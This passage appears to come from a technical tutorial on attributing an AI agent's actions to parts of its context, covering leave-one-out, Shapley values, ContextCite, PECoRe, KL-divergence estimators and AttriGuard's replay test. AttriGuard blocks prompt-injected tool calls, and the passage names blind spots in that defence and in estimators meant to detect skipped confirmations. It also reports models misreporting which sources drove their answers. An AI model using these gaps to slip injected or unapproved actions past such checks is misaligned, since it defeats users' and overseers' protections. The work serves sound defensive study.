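An agent's context usually contains several pieces that could have influenced an action, such as the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results. Suppose the scheduling assistant retrieves two notes. It books Friday with probability 0.90 when it has both and 0.05 when it has neither, so removing both lowers the log-probability of the booking by log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 nats. How to divide this total between the notes depends on how likely the assistant would be to book Friday with each note alone.

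### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one piece at a time and leaves the rest in place. Let $N$ be the set of all the pieces, and let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of a fixed output when the context contains only the pieces in $S$. The leave-one-out score of piece $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This is an ordinary log-probability shift whose reference context is the full context with piece $i$ deleted. The table applies it to two pairs of notes, one redundant and one complementary. Each redundant note lists everyone as free on Friday, so either is enough. One complementary note lists everyone as free on the day of the budget review and the other gives the review's date as Friday, so the assistant needs both.

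| | Redundant notes | Complementary notes |
|---|---|---|
| P(book Friday) with neither note | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(book Friday) with one note | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| P(book Friday) with both notes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out score of each note (nats) | 0 | 2.89 |
| Sum of the two scores (nats) | 0 | 5.78 |
| Effect of removing both notes (nats) | 2.89 | 2.89 |

Each score correctly measures what happens when one note is deleted. The deletion changes nothing if the other note is redundant with it, and removes the whole effect if the two are complementary. But two zeros don't mean the notes didn't matter, and the scores shouldn't be added up as if they were shares of a total.

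Redundancy is common in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar problem when dividing credit among agents on a team. In one case the reference values for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. When every agent had an identical clone, leave-one-out failed because the clone could do the missing agent's work.

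Leave-one-out scoring of $m$ pieces takes $m + 1$ passes, one for the full context and one for each deletion (*Jevidence*, 2026). This is practical for a few documents but not for every token of a long context. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by giving each token an adjustable weight, which can partially suppress the token by weakening the attention the model gives it. They then estimate all the leave-one-out values from derivatives of the output's score with respect to these weights, taken in random directions.

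Liaw and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms of the score's Taylor series shrink quickly, a property they call stability. Under this assumption, the number of model calls needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of tokens. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B. The method requires access to the model's gradients. Since it estimates the same quantities as direct deletion, redundant notes would still score zero.

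### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a group's payoff among its members in 1953. Applied to context, it adds the pieces one at a time, records how much each raises the output's log-probability, and averages the results over every possible order of addition. For $n$ pieces, the Shapley value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

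The fraction is the share of orders in which the analyst adds exactly the pieces in $S$ before piece $i$. The order of addition is separate from position in the prompt, so each piece can stay in its original place.

Two notes can be added in two orders. If the notes are redundant, the first one added contributes 2.89 nats and the second contributes nothing. If they are complementary, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 2.89 nats. A note's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, so each note's value is 1.45 nats in both cases.

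The values always add up to the total effect, which leave-one-out scores don't. But the equal answer hides a practical difference. To prevent the Friday booking, an auditor would have to remove both redundant notes but only one complementary note. A separate interaction term distinguishes the cases:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction term is −2.89 nats for the redundant notes and +2.89 for the complementary ones. With two pieces, it also equals the sum of the leave-one-out scores minus the total effect, so an analyst who has scored the context with both notes, with each one alone and with neither can calculate it without running the model again. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares systems for finding documents, likewise reports an interaction term alongside Shapley values, but with the opposite sign.

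A piece's Shapley value also depends on how many other pieces provide the same information. If the assistant retrieved ten redundant notes instead of two, each would receive 0.29 nats. A note can therefore have a low value because it has many substitutes, even if it would have a large effect on its own.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring the output with every subset of the pieces, which means 4 subsets for two pieces but more than a million for twenty. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual approximation: draw random orders, add the pieces one by one, and average each piece's contribution. Fifty random orders of twenty pieces still take about 1,000 scoring passes. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared methods for selecting useful context and found that leave-one-out is reasonable when computation is limited, but Shapley values are better when accuracy matters. Other methods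 estimate interactions directly by assuming that only a few are important. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier algorithm, SPEX, extended this approach to about 1,000 pieces.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid scoring every subset by fitting a simple model to a random sample of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and make several altered copies of it. In each copy, every source has an independent 50% chance of removal.
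2. Score the original response under each altered context, using teacher-forced scoring. To study one statement, score only its tokens and keep the earlier part of the response in place.
3. Convert each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present.
4. Read the weight of each source in the fitted model as its score.

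If $x_j$ is 1 when source $j$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

Log-odds suit a linear model because they have no upper limit. Suppose each of two notes multiplies the odds of a Friday booking by 20, starting from a probability of 0.05. One note raises the probability to 0.51, and both raise it to 0.95. On the log-odds scale, each note adds 3.00. On the log-probability scale, the first adds 2.33 nats and the second only 0.62, so the notes would look partly redundant merely because a probability can't exceed 1. For a long response, whose probability is close to zero, the two scales are nearly the same.

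The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits contexts in which only a few sources matter. If $k$ of $d$ sources are relevant, the number of altered contexts needed grows roughly as $k \log d$ rather than in proportion to $d$. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a model for 98 sentences using 32 altered contexts. The model attributed the response mainly to two sentences whose effects were close to additive.

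The linear model can't represent the difference between the redundant and complementary notes. If all four combinations of notes are equally common and the penalty is ignored, the model gives each note a weight of 2.57 in both cases. When only one note is present, it predicts a Friday booking with probability 0.71 for the redundant pair (the true value is 0.90) and 0.16 for the complementary pair (the true value is 0.05).

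The problem grows with the number of copies. With five redundant notes, the booking becomes unlikely only when all five are absent, which happens in only about one altered context in 32. The weights would be 0.32 each, or 1.6 in total, although removing all five notes lowers the log-odds by 5.14. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They recommend holding back a few altered contexts and checking the model's predictions on them.

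### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses a new set of random removals. It predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, then calculates the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the predictions ranked all the removals correctly.

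Both tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks: questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and news summaries (CNN/DailyMail). With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Using up to 256 altered contexts could improve it further. Leave-one-out is by definition the best method for finding the single source whose removal causes the largest drop, but it needs a pass for every source. The TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

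Trinh and colleagues later repeated the comparison with other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, partly by scoring with smaller models. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples. The table gives the LDS for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
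| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Trinh and colleagues warn that LDS favours ContextCite because it tests predictions of the same kind of random removal that ContextCite learns from. For Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's LDS was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than AttriBoT's. When they removed the single highest-scoring source for Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT's choices caused drops about 1.6 to 2 times as large as ContextCite's on all three benchmarks. This single-source test is more relevant to an analyst who plans to delete one document.

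Kernel SHAP fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but weights the subsets of sources so that the result approximates Shapley values. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, ContextCite identified sources whose removal had larger effects than those Kernel SHAP identified, particularly with few altered contexts. ContextCite was less accurate when the sources were single words, perhaps because words in a sentence depend heavily on one another.

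According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, even with only 32 altered contexts, though the passes can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that moves most of the computation to an initial training stage. The method learns how much weight to give each attention head, then scores sources using only the attention they receive. The learned weights performed about as well as a separate regression with many altered contexts, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention heads did poorly.

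Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Charlie followed by one that begins with "He". Without the first sentence, "He" may refer to someone else. The deletion then both removes the first sentence's information and changes the meaning of the second, and both effects count toward the deleted sentence's score.

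### Context length probing

Instead of removing pieces from a full context, an analyst can start with the text just before an output and extend it backwards. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, do this one token at a time. If $P_L$ is the model's next-token distribution given the last $L$ tokens, and $L_{\max}$ is the longest context tested, they calculate

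$$D_L = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{L_{\max}} \,\big\|\, P_L\big).$$

The divergence $D_L$ measures how far the prediction from a context of $L$ tokens is from the prediction from the longest context. The score of the token that extends the context from $L-1$ to $L$ tokens is the fall in divergence, $D_{L-1} - D_L$. The score is negative if the token moves the prediction further from the one based on the longest context.

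In one passage, an owl flies into a dining room and a guest runs out, and the text later explains that she is "mortally afraid of birds". Tokens from "owl" and "swooped" caused some of the largest falls in the divergence for "birds", even though they came much earlier.

Cífka and Liutkus emphasise that a high score means a token adds information not already present in the text after it, not that the token is important on its own. Suppose one note comes earlier in the context than the other, and consider only whether the assistant books Friday. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the notes is 2.38 nats. If the notes are redundant, the later one receives all 2.38 nats, and if they are complementary, the earlier one does. Context length probing adds the notes in a single order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders.

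"Black-box Language Model Explanation by Context Length Probing" reports tests of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on eight documents with 20,672 tokens in total. Most of the improvement in predictions came from the first few hundred tokens of context. The importance scores of context tokens fell roughly in inverse proportion to their distance from the predicted token, which fits the idea that distant text often repeats information available nearby. Predictions of proper nouns, however, kept improving as the context grew. Scoring every token of a document at every context length takes about one model run per token, although skipping some lengths reduces the number of runs.

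### PECoRe

With ContextCite, the analyst must choose which statement to explain. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) proposes PECoRe, which first finds the parts of an output that depend on the context.

PECoRe's main application is translation with preceding sentences as context. The model first translates a sentence with that context, and PECoRe then scores the same translation without it. At each token, PECoRe compares the two next-token distributions and selects the tokens where the difference is unusually large. For example, French has masculine and feminine words for "they", so an earlier sentence may determine whether the model writes "ils" or "elles" while hardly changing the rest of the translation.

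In the second step, PECoRe looks for the cause of each difference. It uses gradients to calculate how strongly the difference would respond to a small change in each context token's representation, and selects the tokens with the largest gradients as cues. It outputs pairs, such as "elles" and the earlier feminine noun that led to it.

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English–French translations in which people had marked the context-dependent words and their cues. For the first step, KL divergence agreed with the human annotations as well as or better than measures that used only the probability of the word the model wrote. Changes in the probabilities of the other words evidently carry useful information. For the second step, agreement varied widely between examples and was lower when PECoRe found the context-dependent words itself than when it started from the human annotations.

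Agreement with people doesn't prove that a cue influenced the model. In one set of 250 translations, the most accurate model chose the right word 83% of the time, but it was right with context and wrong without it in only 58% of the translations. In many of the others, its default choice happened to be correct, so it didn't need the cue that a person might mark. Gradients describe the effect of a small change, and Liaw and colleagues caution that such local estimates can understate the effect of deletion.

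PECoRe also helps find mistakes nobody thought to test for. One model translated a sports score of "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced the error to a time, "10:00", in the previous sentence.

### Dependence and internal reliance

A piece of context can take part in the model's computation without changing its answer. If a user suggests that Paris is the capital of France, the model might take the answer from the suggestion even though it would have given the same answer from memory. Removing the suggestion would show that the answer doesn't depend on it, but not how the model got it.

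Zhou and colleagues make this distinction explicit by defining influence as "dependence, not internal reliance". A source that supports an answer the model would give anyway counts as non-influential. Their annotators found two cases in which a source was labelled non-influential but the model's written reasoning deferred to it. In one, the model did not recognise a phrase in the question and followed a search result, although it usually gave the same answer without it.

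Log-probability shifts can detect some of this reinforcement. If a source raises an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.99, the shift is 0.21 nats, whereas sampling four new answers without the source would usually result in the source being labeled non-influential. A shift of zero still doesn't rule out that the model relies on the source internally, because the model may compute the same probability in a different way when the source is absent.

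The label also has the redundancy problem, because Zhou and colleagues withhold one piece at a time. If two sources support the same answer and either alone would be enough, both count as non-influential. Their prompts with several sources avoid this case because the sources support conflicting answers.

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, teaches models to report what their answers depended on. They take a model's own responses, each of which ends with a line stating what the answer depended on, and rewrite only that line to match the counterfactual label. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. All four open models improved, and Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on influential and non-influential cases rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The same training with shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels rather than practice with the format.

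Errors still came mainly from cases where the answer agreed with a source. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.77 when tested only on answers that matched the user's suggestion. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the model wrongly credited a source, and in 48 of them it would have given the same answer without that source.

What the models learned also depended on the kinds of source in the training data. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, while training on four kinds of source raised it to 0.84. When a prompt contained two conflicting sources, training on single sources raised three models' scores from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. The two Qwen models still named another AI's answer in only 8 to 9% of the cases where it was influential. Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning the model without each source as the reference standard,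 although this requires more runs as the number of sources grows.

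## Estimating the measures from samples and limited access

The scheduling assistant's shift of 5.01 nats and divergence of 0.636 nats came from a table of invented probabilities. For a real agent, how an analyst obtains the probabilities depends on their access to the model. Anyone who runs the model can read the probability of every token. Many commercial interfaces return only a few token probabilities or none, so the analyst must work from sampled outputs or use probabilities from another model.

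### Exact values with full access

With full access, two scoring passes give the shift of a fixed output exactly, apart from rounding, without any sampling. The KL divergence can also be computed exactly if the agent has a short list of possible actions and each has only one wording. For the scheduling assistant, this takes eight passes, one for each of four texts under each of two contexts. The passes within each context can share most of their computation because the four texts follow the same input.

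In each context, the probabilities should add up to almost 1. If they don't, the list of actions is incomplete, and the analyst can put the remainder in an "other" category. If the analyst scored only the two bookings, the remainder would be 0.25 with the note and 0.399 without it, and the divergence over the three categories would be 0.635 nats. This is a lower bound, slightly below the true 0.636, because merging actions can't increase a divergence. Rescaling the two bookings to add up to 1 would give 0.781 nats, which is the divergence between the distributions over days, given that the assistant books.

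### Many texts for one action

Most actions have more than one wording. An assistant might give the day of a meeting as "Friday" or as a calendar date, and the program that receives the call would book the same slot. The probability of an action $a$ is therefore the sum over every text that expresses it:

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{y \text{ expresses } a} P(y \mid c).$$

Scoring only one of these texts leaves out the rest of the sum, and the error doesn't necessarily cancel when the analyst subtracts one context from the other. The probability of a text is the probability of the action times the probability of that wording given the action, so

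$$\Delta(y) = \Delta(a) + \big[\log P(y \mid a, c) - \log P(y \mid a, c')\big].$$

The bracket measures how much the context changes the wording. In this example, the note says "Friday", and the assistant tends to copy it.

| Text of the Friday booking | With the note | Without the note | Shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day written as "Friday" | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 6.55 |
| Day written as a date | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 2.53 |
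| Either | 0.15 | 0.001 | 5.01 |

Scoring only the text with "Friday" would overstate the effect on the booking by 1.54 nats, and scoring only the text with the date would understate it by 2.48 nats. Treating the two texts as separate actions also raises the KL divergence from 0.636 to 0.827 nats, and the extra 0.191 nats reflects only the change in wording.

The simplest remedy is to restrict the output so that very few texts can express each action. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mini-Psych-Agent* for agents that carry out psychological tasks, such as choosing between gambles. The agents had to reply with a single number in a fixed format, without reasoning. Some tokens denote the same number, such as a digit with and without a leading space, so the researchers added up the probabilities of these tokens and normalized the totals over the valid actions. They excluded three of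 the 23 tasks with discrete choices because the action labels took more than one token. If an agent reasons freely before acting, the sum must also cover every reasoning trace that could lead to the action.

### Three estimators for open-ended outputs

An agent that writes emails or code has too many possible outputs to list. The analyst can instead sample $M$ texts $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ under the actual context, score each under both contexts and average the shifts:

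$$\hat{D}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{P(y^{(m)} \mid c)}{P(y^{(m)} \mid c')}.$$

This average is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, and its variance is the variance of a single shift divided by $M$. For the scheduling assistant, a single shift has a standard deviation of 1.85 nats, nearly three times the true divergence of 0.636, because 15% of draws are Friday bookings with a shift of 5.01 and the rest have shifts of zero or less. With 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.18.

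The plain average can also be negative, although a KL divergence can't. About 20% of sets of ten draws contain no Friday booking, and their average is negative unless every draw is a Tuesday booking.

John Schulman proposed a non-negative version in 2020, and many libraries for training language models with reinforcement learning now use it. It adds a term to each shift:

$$\hat{D}_{\text{Schulman}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[ \log \frac{P(y^{(m)} \mid c)}{P(y^{(m)} \mid c')} + \frac{P(y^{(m)} \mid c')}{P(y^{(m)} \mid c)} - 1 \right].$$

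The inequality $\log x \le x - 1$ ensures that no bracket is negative. The added term averages to zero over texts drawn under the actual context, so the estimator is still unbiased, provided that every text possible under the reference context is also possible under the actual one. If the harness offers a tool only in the reference context, the estimate will be too low on average by the probability of using the tool in that context.

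For the scheduling note, the added term reduces the standard deviation of one draw from 1.85 to 1.42 nats. But it can make the estimate much worse. In the earlier example, an agent asks for confirmation in half of its runs until a document reduces this to one run in a thousand. When the agent does ask, the probability ratio in the added term is 500. This raises the standard deviation of one draw from 0.22 nats with the plain average to 15.6 with Schulman's version. About 90% of the time, a hundred draws contain no request for confirmation, and Schulman's version then gives 0.19 nats instead of the true 0.685. It is therefore risky for detecting skipped safeguards.

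Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a third estimator. It uses Rao–Blackwellization, a general technique that replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average. They sample texts as before, but at each position they compute the full divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the token that the model happened to write:

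$$\hat{D}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big( p(\cdot \mid c, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p(\cdot \mid c', y^{(m)}_{<t}) \Big).$$

Each term is a sum over the whole vocabulary and can't be negative. The estimator is unbiased, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance never exceeds that of the plain average, provided both variances are finite. It needs no extra model runs, because the model already computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, but the analyst needs access to all of these probabilities in both contexts.

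The scheduling assistant first chooses whether to check the calendar, book or ask, and this choice contributes 0.051 nats to every draw. If it books, the choice of day contributes another 0.781 nats. Each draw therefore gives 0.83 nats if the assistant books, whichever day it picks, and 0.05 nats if it doesn't. The table compares the three estimators.

| Estimator | SD of one draw, scheduling note (nats) | Standard error with 100 draws (nats) | SD of one draw, suppressed confirmation (nats) |
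|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.85 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Schulman's version | 1.42 | 0.14 | 15.6 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0 |

If the first token determines whether the agent asks, the estimator computes the whole divergence exactly, so the last entry is zero. For the scheduling note, the plain average would need about 30 times as many draws to match the Rao–Blackwellized estimate.

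Amini and colleagues measured smaller gains on real text. They started with a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, fine-tuned it to write positive ones, and estimated the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original. This compares two models rather than two contexts, but the formulas are the same. They drew 4,000 texts for each of 512 prompts. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation for different numbers of texts per estimate.

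| Estimator | 1 text | 5 texts | 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's version | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Schulman's version with the best multiplier | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator reduced the standard deviation by about a third, roughly as much as doubling the number of samples would. Schulman's version was far noisier than the plain average, and its mean was too low. It did worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the old model gave a much higher probability. These reviews have huge ratios, like the rare request for confirmation. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratios, though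 the mean would also be too low if the samples missed a few texts with very large ratios.

The "best multiplier" version scales the added term by a constant chosen to minimise the variance. In theory its variance can't be higher than the plain average's, and in the scheduling example it would cut the standard deviation to 0.82 nats. On the film reviews it made no visible difference. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is also unbiased, made no visible difference there either. It counts each distinct text once and weights its log-ratio by the text's probability divided by its chance of appearing in the sample.

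Even the Rao–Blackwellized estimator uses only the paths that the agent sampled. If a document affects the agent's behavior only after the agent opens a tool it uses once in a thousand runs, a hundred samples will usually miss the effect. All three estimators also measure the divergence between distributions over texts rather than actions. For the Friday booking with two wordings, they would converge on 0.827 nats, and the analyst would have to merge the wordings to get the 0.636 nats for actions.

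### Estimates from counts

If an interface returns text without probabilities, the analyst can run the agent many times in each context, sort the outputs into actions and use the observed frequencies to estimate the probabilities. This handles different wordings, since every text that leads to a Friday booking counts as a Friday booking. But chance differences between the two sets of outputs look like an effect of the context.

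Suppose an analyst draws two sets of 20 actions from the same context. The true divergence is zero, but the frequencies will almost never match exactly, and any mismatch makes the estimate positive. For $k$ actions and sets of $n$ and $n_0$ draws, the usual large-sample approximation to the average false divergence is

$$\frac{k-1}{2} \left( \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n_0} \right).$$

With four actions and 20 draws in each set, this is 0.15 nats, almost a quarter of the scheduling note's true divergence. The approximation is rough at this sample size because some actions appear only once or not at all. With 200 draws in each set it falls to 0.015 nats, but it would be 0.08 nats if the agent had 17 actions of similar probability. Dividing actions more finely therefore creates more false effects, though it also reveals more real ones. An analyst can measure the false effect by running the agent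 in two separate batches under the same context and applying the same formula.

Rare actions cause a more serious problem. Without the note, a Friday booking has probability 0.001, so 20 draws contain none 98% of the time. With the note, 20 draws contain at least one 96% of the time. So in about 94% of such experiments, the Friday booking appears with the note and never without it, and the estimated KL divergence is infinite. The analyst would need about 3,000 draws without the note for a 95% chance of seeing at least one Friday booking.

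Smoothing removes the infinities by adding a constant to every count before computing the frequencies. Suppose the counts are as close as possible to their expected values. With the note, the assistant checks the calendar 4 times, books Tuesday 12 times, books Friday 3 times and asks once. Without it, the counts are 6, 12, 0 and 2.

| Added to each count | Estimated shift for Friday (nats) | Estimated KL divergence (nats) |
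|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 5.71 | 0.74 |
| True value | 5.01 | 0.636 |

The results depend more on the constant than on the data. Large constants make the two distributions more similar and hide most of the effect, while small ones can exaggerate it. The 0.01 row is close to the truth only because the constant happens to imply a probability near 0.001, which the analyst wouldn't know. If an action never appears in 20 draws, its probability could still be as high as 0.14 (the upper 95% limit). That is close to the Friday booking's probability of 0.15 with the note, so these counts can't rule out a shift close to zero.

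The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite without smoothing, but chance differences between the samples still inflate it. A better method, where the interface allows it, is to use the samples only to find which actions occur, then compute each action's probability in both contexts.

### Estimates from a few visible probabilities

Some interfaces return the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. Cao and colleagues based their estimates on these probabilities rather than on counts. They compared each agent with a small neural network trained to predict human choices in the same task, so their reference is a second model rather than an altered context. They had saved the action at each decision but not its probability, so they sent every request again and asked for the five most likely tokens. Their analysis covers 180,244 decisions by two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash.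 A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, returned no probabilities.

The cut-off at five tokens did little harm here. No decision had more than five valid actions, and any action missing from the list was less probable than the fifth token, whose median probability was 0.0000002 for Qwen and 0.000002 for DeepSeek. For an agent with dozens of tools, or one whose actions take several tokens, the missing probabilities could matter more.

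Let $\hat{\pi}_t$ be the recovered action distribution at decision $t$, $\hat{H}_t$ its entropy, $p_t$ the human model's distribution and $a_t$ the saved action. The two estimators are

$$\tilde{D} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \big[ \log \hat{\pi}_t(a_t) - \log p_t(a_t) \big], \qquad \hat{D} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \big[ -\hat{H}_t - \log p_t(a_t) \big].$$

$\tilde{D}$ is the plain average of the log-ratios, excluding the very few decisions whose saved action was not among the returned tokens. $\hat{D}$, which Cao and colleagues use as their main estimate, replaces $\log \hat{\pi}_t(a_t)$ with its exact average, $-\hat{H}_t$. This may not reduce the noise, because the errors in the two terms of $\tilde{D}$ partly cancel. In the scheduling example, a single draw would have a standard deviation of 2.23 nats with $\hat{D}$ and 1.85 with $\tilde{D}$.

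Both estimators are unbiased if the recovered distribution is the one that produced the saved actions. The two distributions could differ, for instance, because Cao and colleagues got DeepSeek's probabilities from another provider, which served a dated snapshot of the same version. A mismatch biases $\tilde{D}$ downward, and biases $\hat{D}$ by the difference between the two distributions' entropies. The gap between the estimates should average zero if there is no mismatch, so it serves as a check. Over all memory settings, the gap was below 0.05 nats in 18 of 20 tasks for Qwen and 16 of 20 for DeepSeek.

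Gaps of that size still matter when the effects are small. Giving the DeepSeek agent its full history of earlier choices, instead of no memory, reduced the estimated divergence from the human model by 0.054 nats with $\hat{D}$ and by 0.024 with $\tilde{D}$, and the 95% interval for the second figure includes zero. For a memory of only the six most recent steps, the estimated change was −0.008 with one estimator and +0.018 with the other. Cao and colleagues treat the divergences as approximate and report both estimates.

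### What one replay can show

AttriGuard's survival test needs no probabilities. It reruns the agent's current step once with rewritten tool results and blocks a call if no equivalent call appears in the rerun.

Suppose the call has probability $r$ under the actual context and $r_0$ under the rewritten one. The log-probability shift is then $\log(r/r_0)$. Once the agent has proposed the call, a replay under the rewritten context fails to reproduce it with probability $1 - r_0$, which does not depend on $r$.

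| Probability under the actual context | Probability under the rewritten context | Shift (nats) | Chance of failing to reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 5.70 | 99.9% |

A call with probability 0.3 in both contexts has a shift of zero, yet it fails the test 70% of the time, as often as a call whose probability fell from 0.95 to 0.3. In the scheduling example, the note makes a calendar check less likely, so the check's shift is negative. If the rewritten context gave the same probabilities as having no note, the check would still fail to reappear in 70% of replays. The test works best when the agent is nearly certain to make legitimate calls and would almost never make the injected ones without the injection.

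He and colleagues bring the agent closer to this case by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most probable token. Some variation remained, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different model or hardware configurations. At zero temperature the test in effect checks whether the most probable call has changed, so it can't detect a large shift in probabilities that leaves the same call on top.

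Differences in wording can also cause false alarms. Suppose an agent almost always emails a summary to the user's manager but phrases it differently each time. Any exact email might have probability 0.02, while the action as a whole has probability 0.9. A test that required an identical call would fail 98% of the time, while one that recognised every version would fail only 10% of the time. Tolerant matching therefore has the same effect as summing the probabilities of all the texts that express one action.

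AttriGuard's matching has three steps. A call fails if the replay contains no call to the same function. It passes if the replay contains one with the same arguments, ignoring superficial differences such as field order. If only the function matches, another language model sees the user's task, the original call and the replayed ones, and judges whether the original is still consistent with the task. This last step does more than recognise paraphrases, since it can pass a call that the model judges suitable for the task, whether or not the call depended on the tool results.

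In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, replacing tolerant matching with exact matching lowered the task completion rate from 70.59% to 64.71% without an attack and from 66.96% to 63.04% under attack. No attack succeeded with either version. The drops are in the expected direction, but the percentages without an attack are consistent with a set of only 34 tasks, which would make the gap two tasks.

A difference in timing can also make a call seem to disappear. An agent may make two independent calls in one step originally but spread them over two steps in the replay. He and colleagues add an instruction telling the agent to make all independent calls together. Without this instruction, the agent completed 67.65% of the tasks when there was no attack.

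Tolerant matching can't help when the agent might reasonably have chosen a different function, and false alarms become more likely as a task gets longer. If each legitimate call reappears in the replay 95% of the time, a task with 18 calls finishes without a false alarm only 40% of the time. On travel planning, where tasks can take up to 18 calls, He and colleagues found a loss of roughly 20% in completed tasks for Llama 3.3 70B. They attribute it to the model's calls varying between the original run and the replay.

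Repeating the replay would give a more precise estimate of $r_0$, but the analyst would also need fresh runs under the actual context to estimate $r$. The ratio of the two frequencies then approximates the shift, and it has the bias and zero-count problems described above.

### Scoring with a stand-in model

If the agent's probabilities are hidden, an analyst can score its output with another model whose probabilities are available. The analyst computes the log-probability that this model assigns to the same output under each of the two contexts, and uses the difference in place of the agent's shift.

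The most direct evidence for this approach comes from models whose own scores are also available. To reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out scoring with large models, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tested smaller models as stand-ins. They took Llama 3.1 70B's answers to questions about several Wikipedia articles and computed each sentence's leave-one-out score with the 70B model and with smaller Llama models. The 70B model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 8B model's and 0.88 with the 1B model's. Stand-ins from other families, such as Mistral 7B, were somewhat less accurate at finding the sentences that had the largest effect on the 70B model.

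The small model's shifts could all be half as large as the large model's and still correlate perfectly with them. The results therefore support using a stand-in to rank sources more than to report how many nats each one contributes. Ranking is also easier here because only a few sentences usually matter to an answer.

In one of AttriBoT's methods, the small stand-in model scores every sentence, and the large model then rescores only the highest-ranked ones. The 8B model's ten highest-ranked sentences, out of about 41 on average, included 85% of the sentences that scored unusually high under the 70B model. The large model rescores the selected sentences in a context that omits the rest, so their scores can differ from those in the full context.

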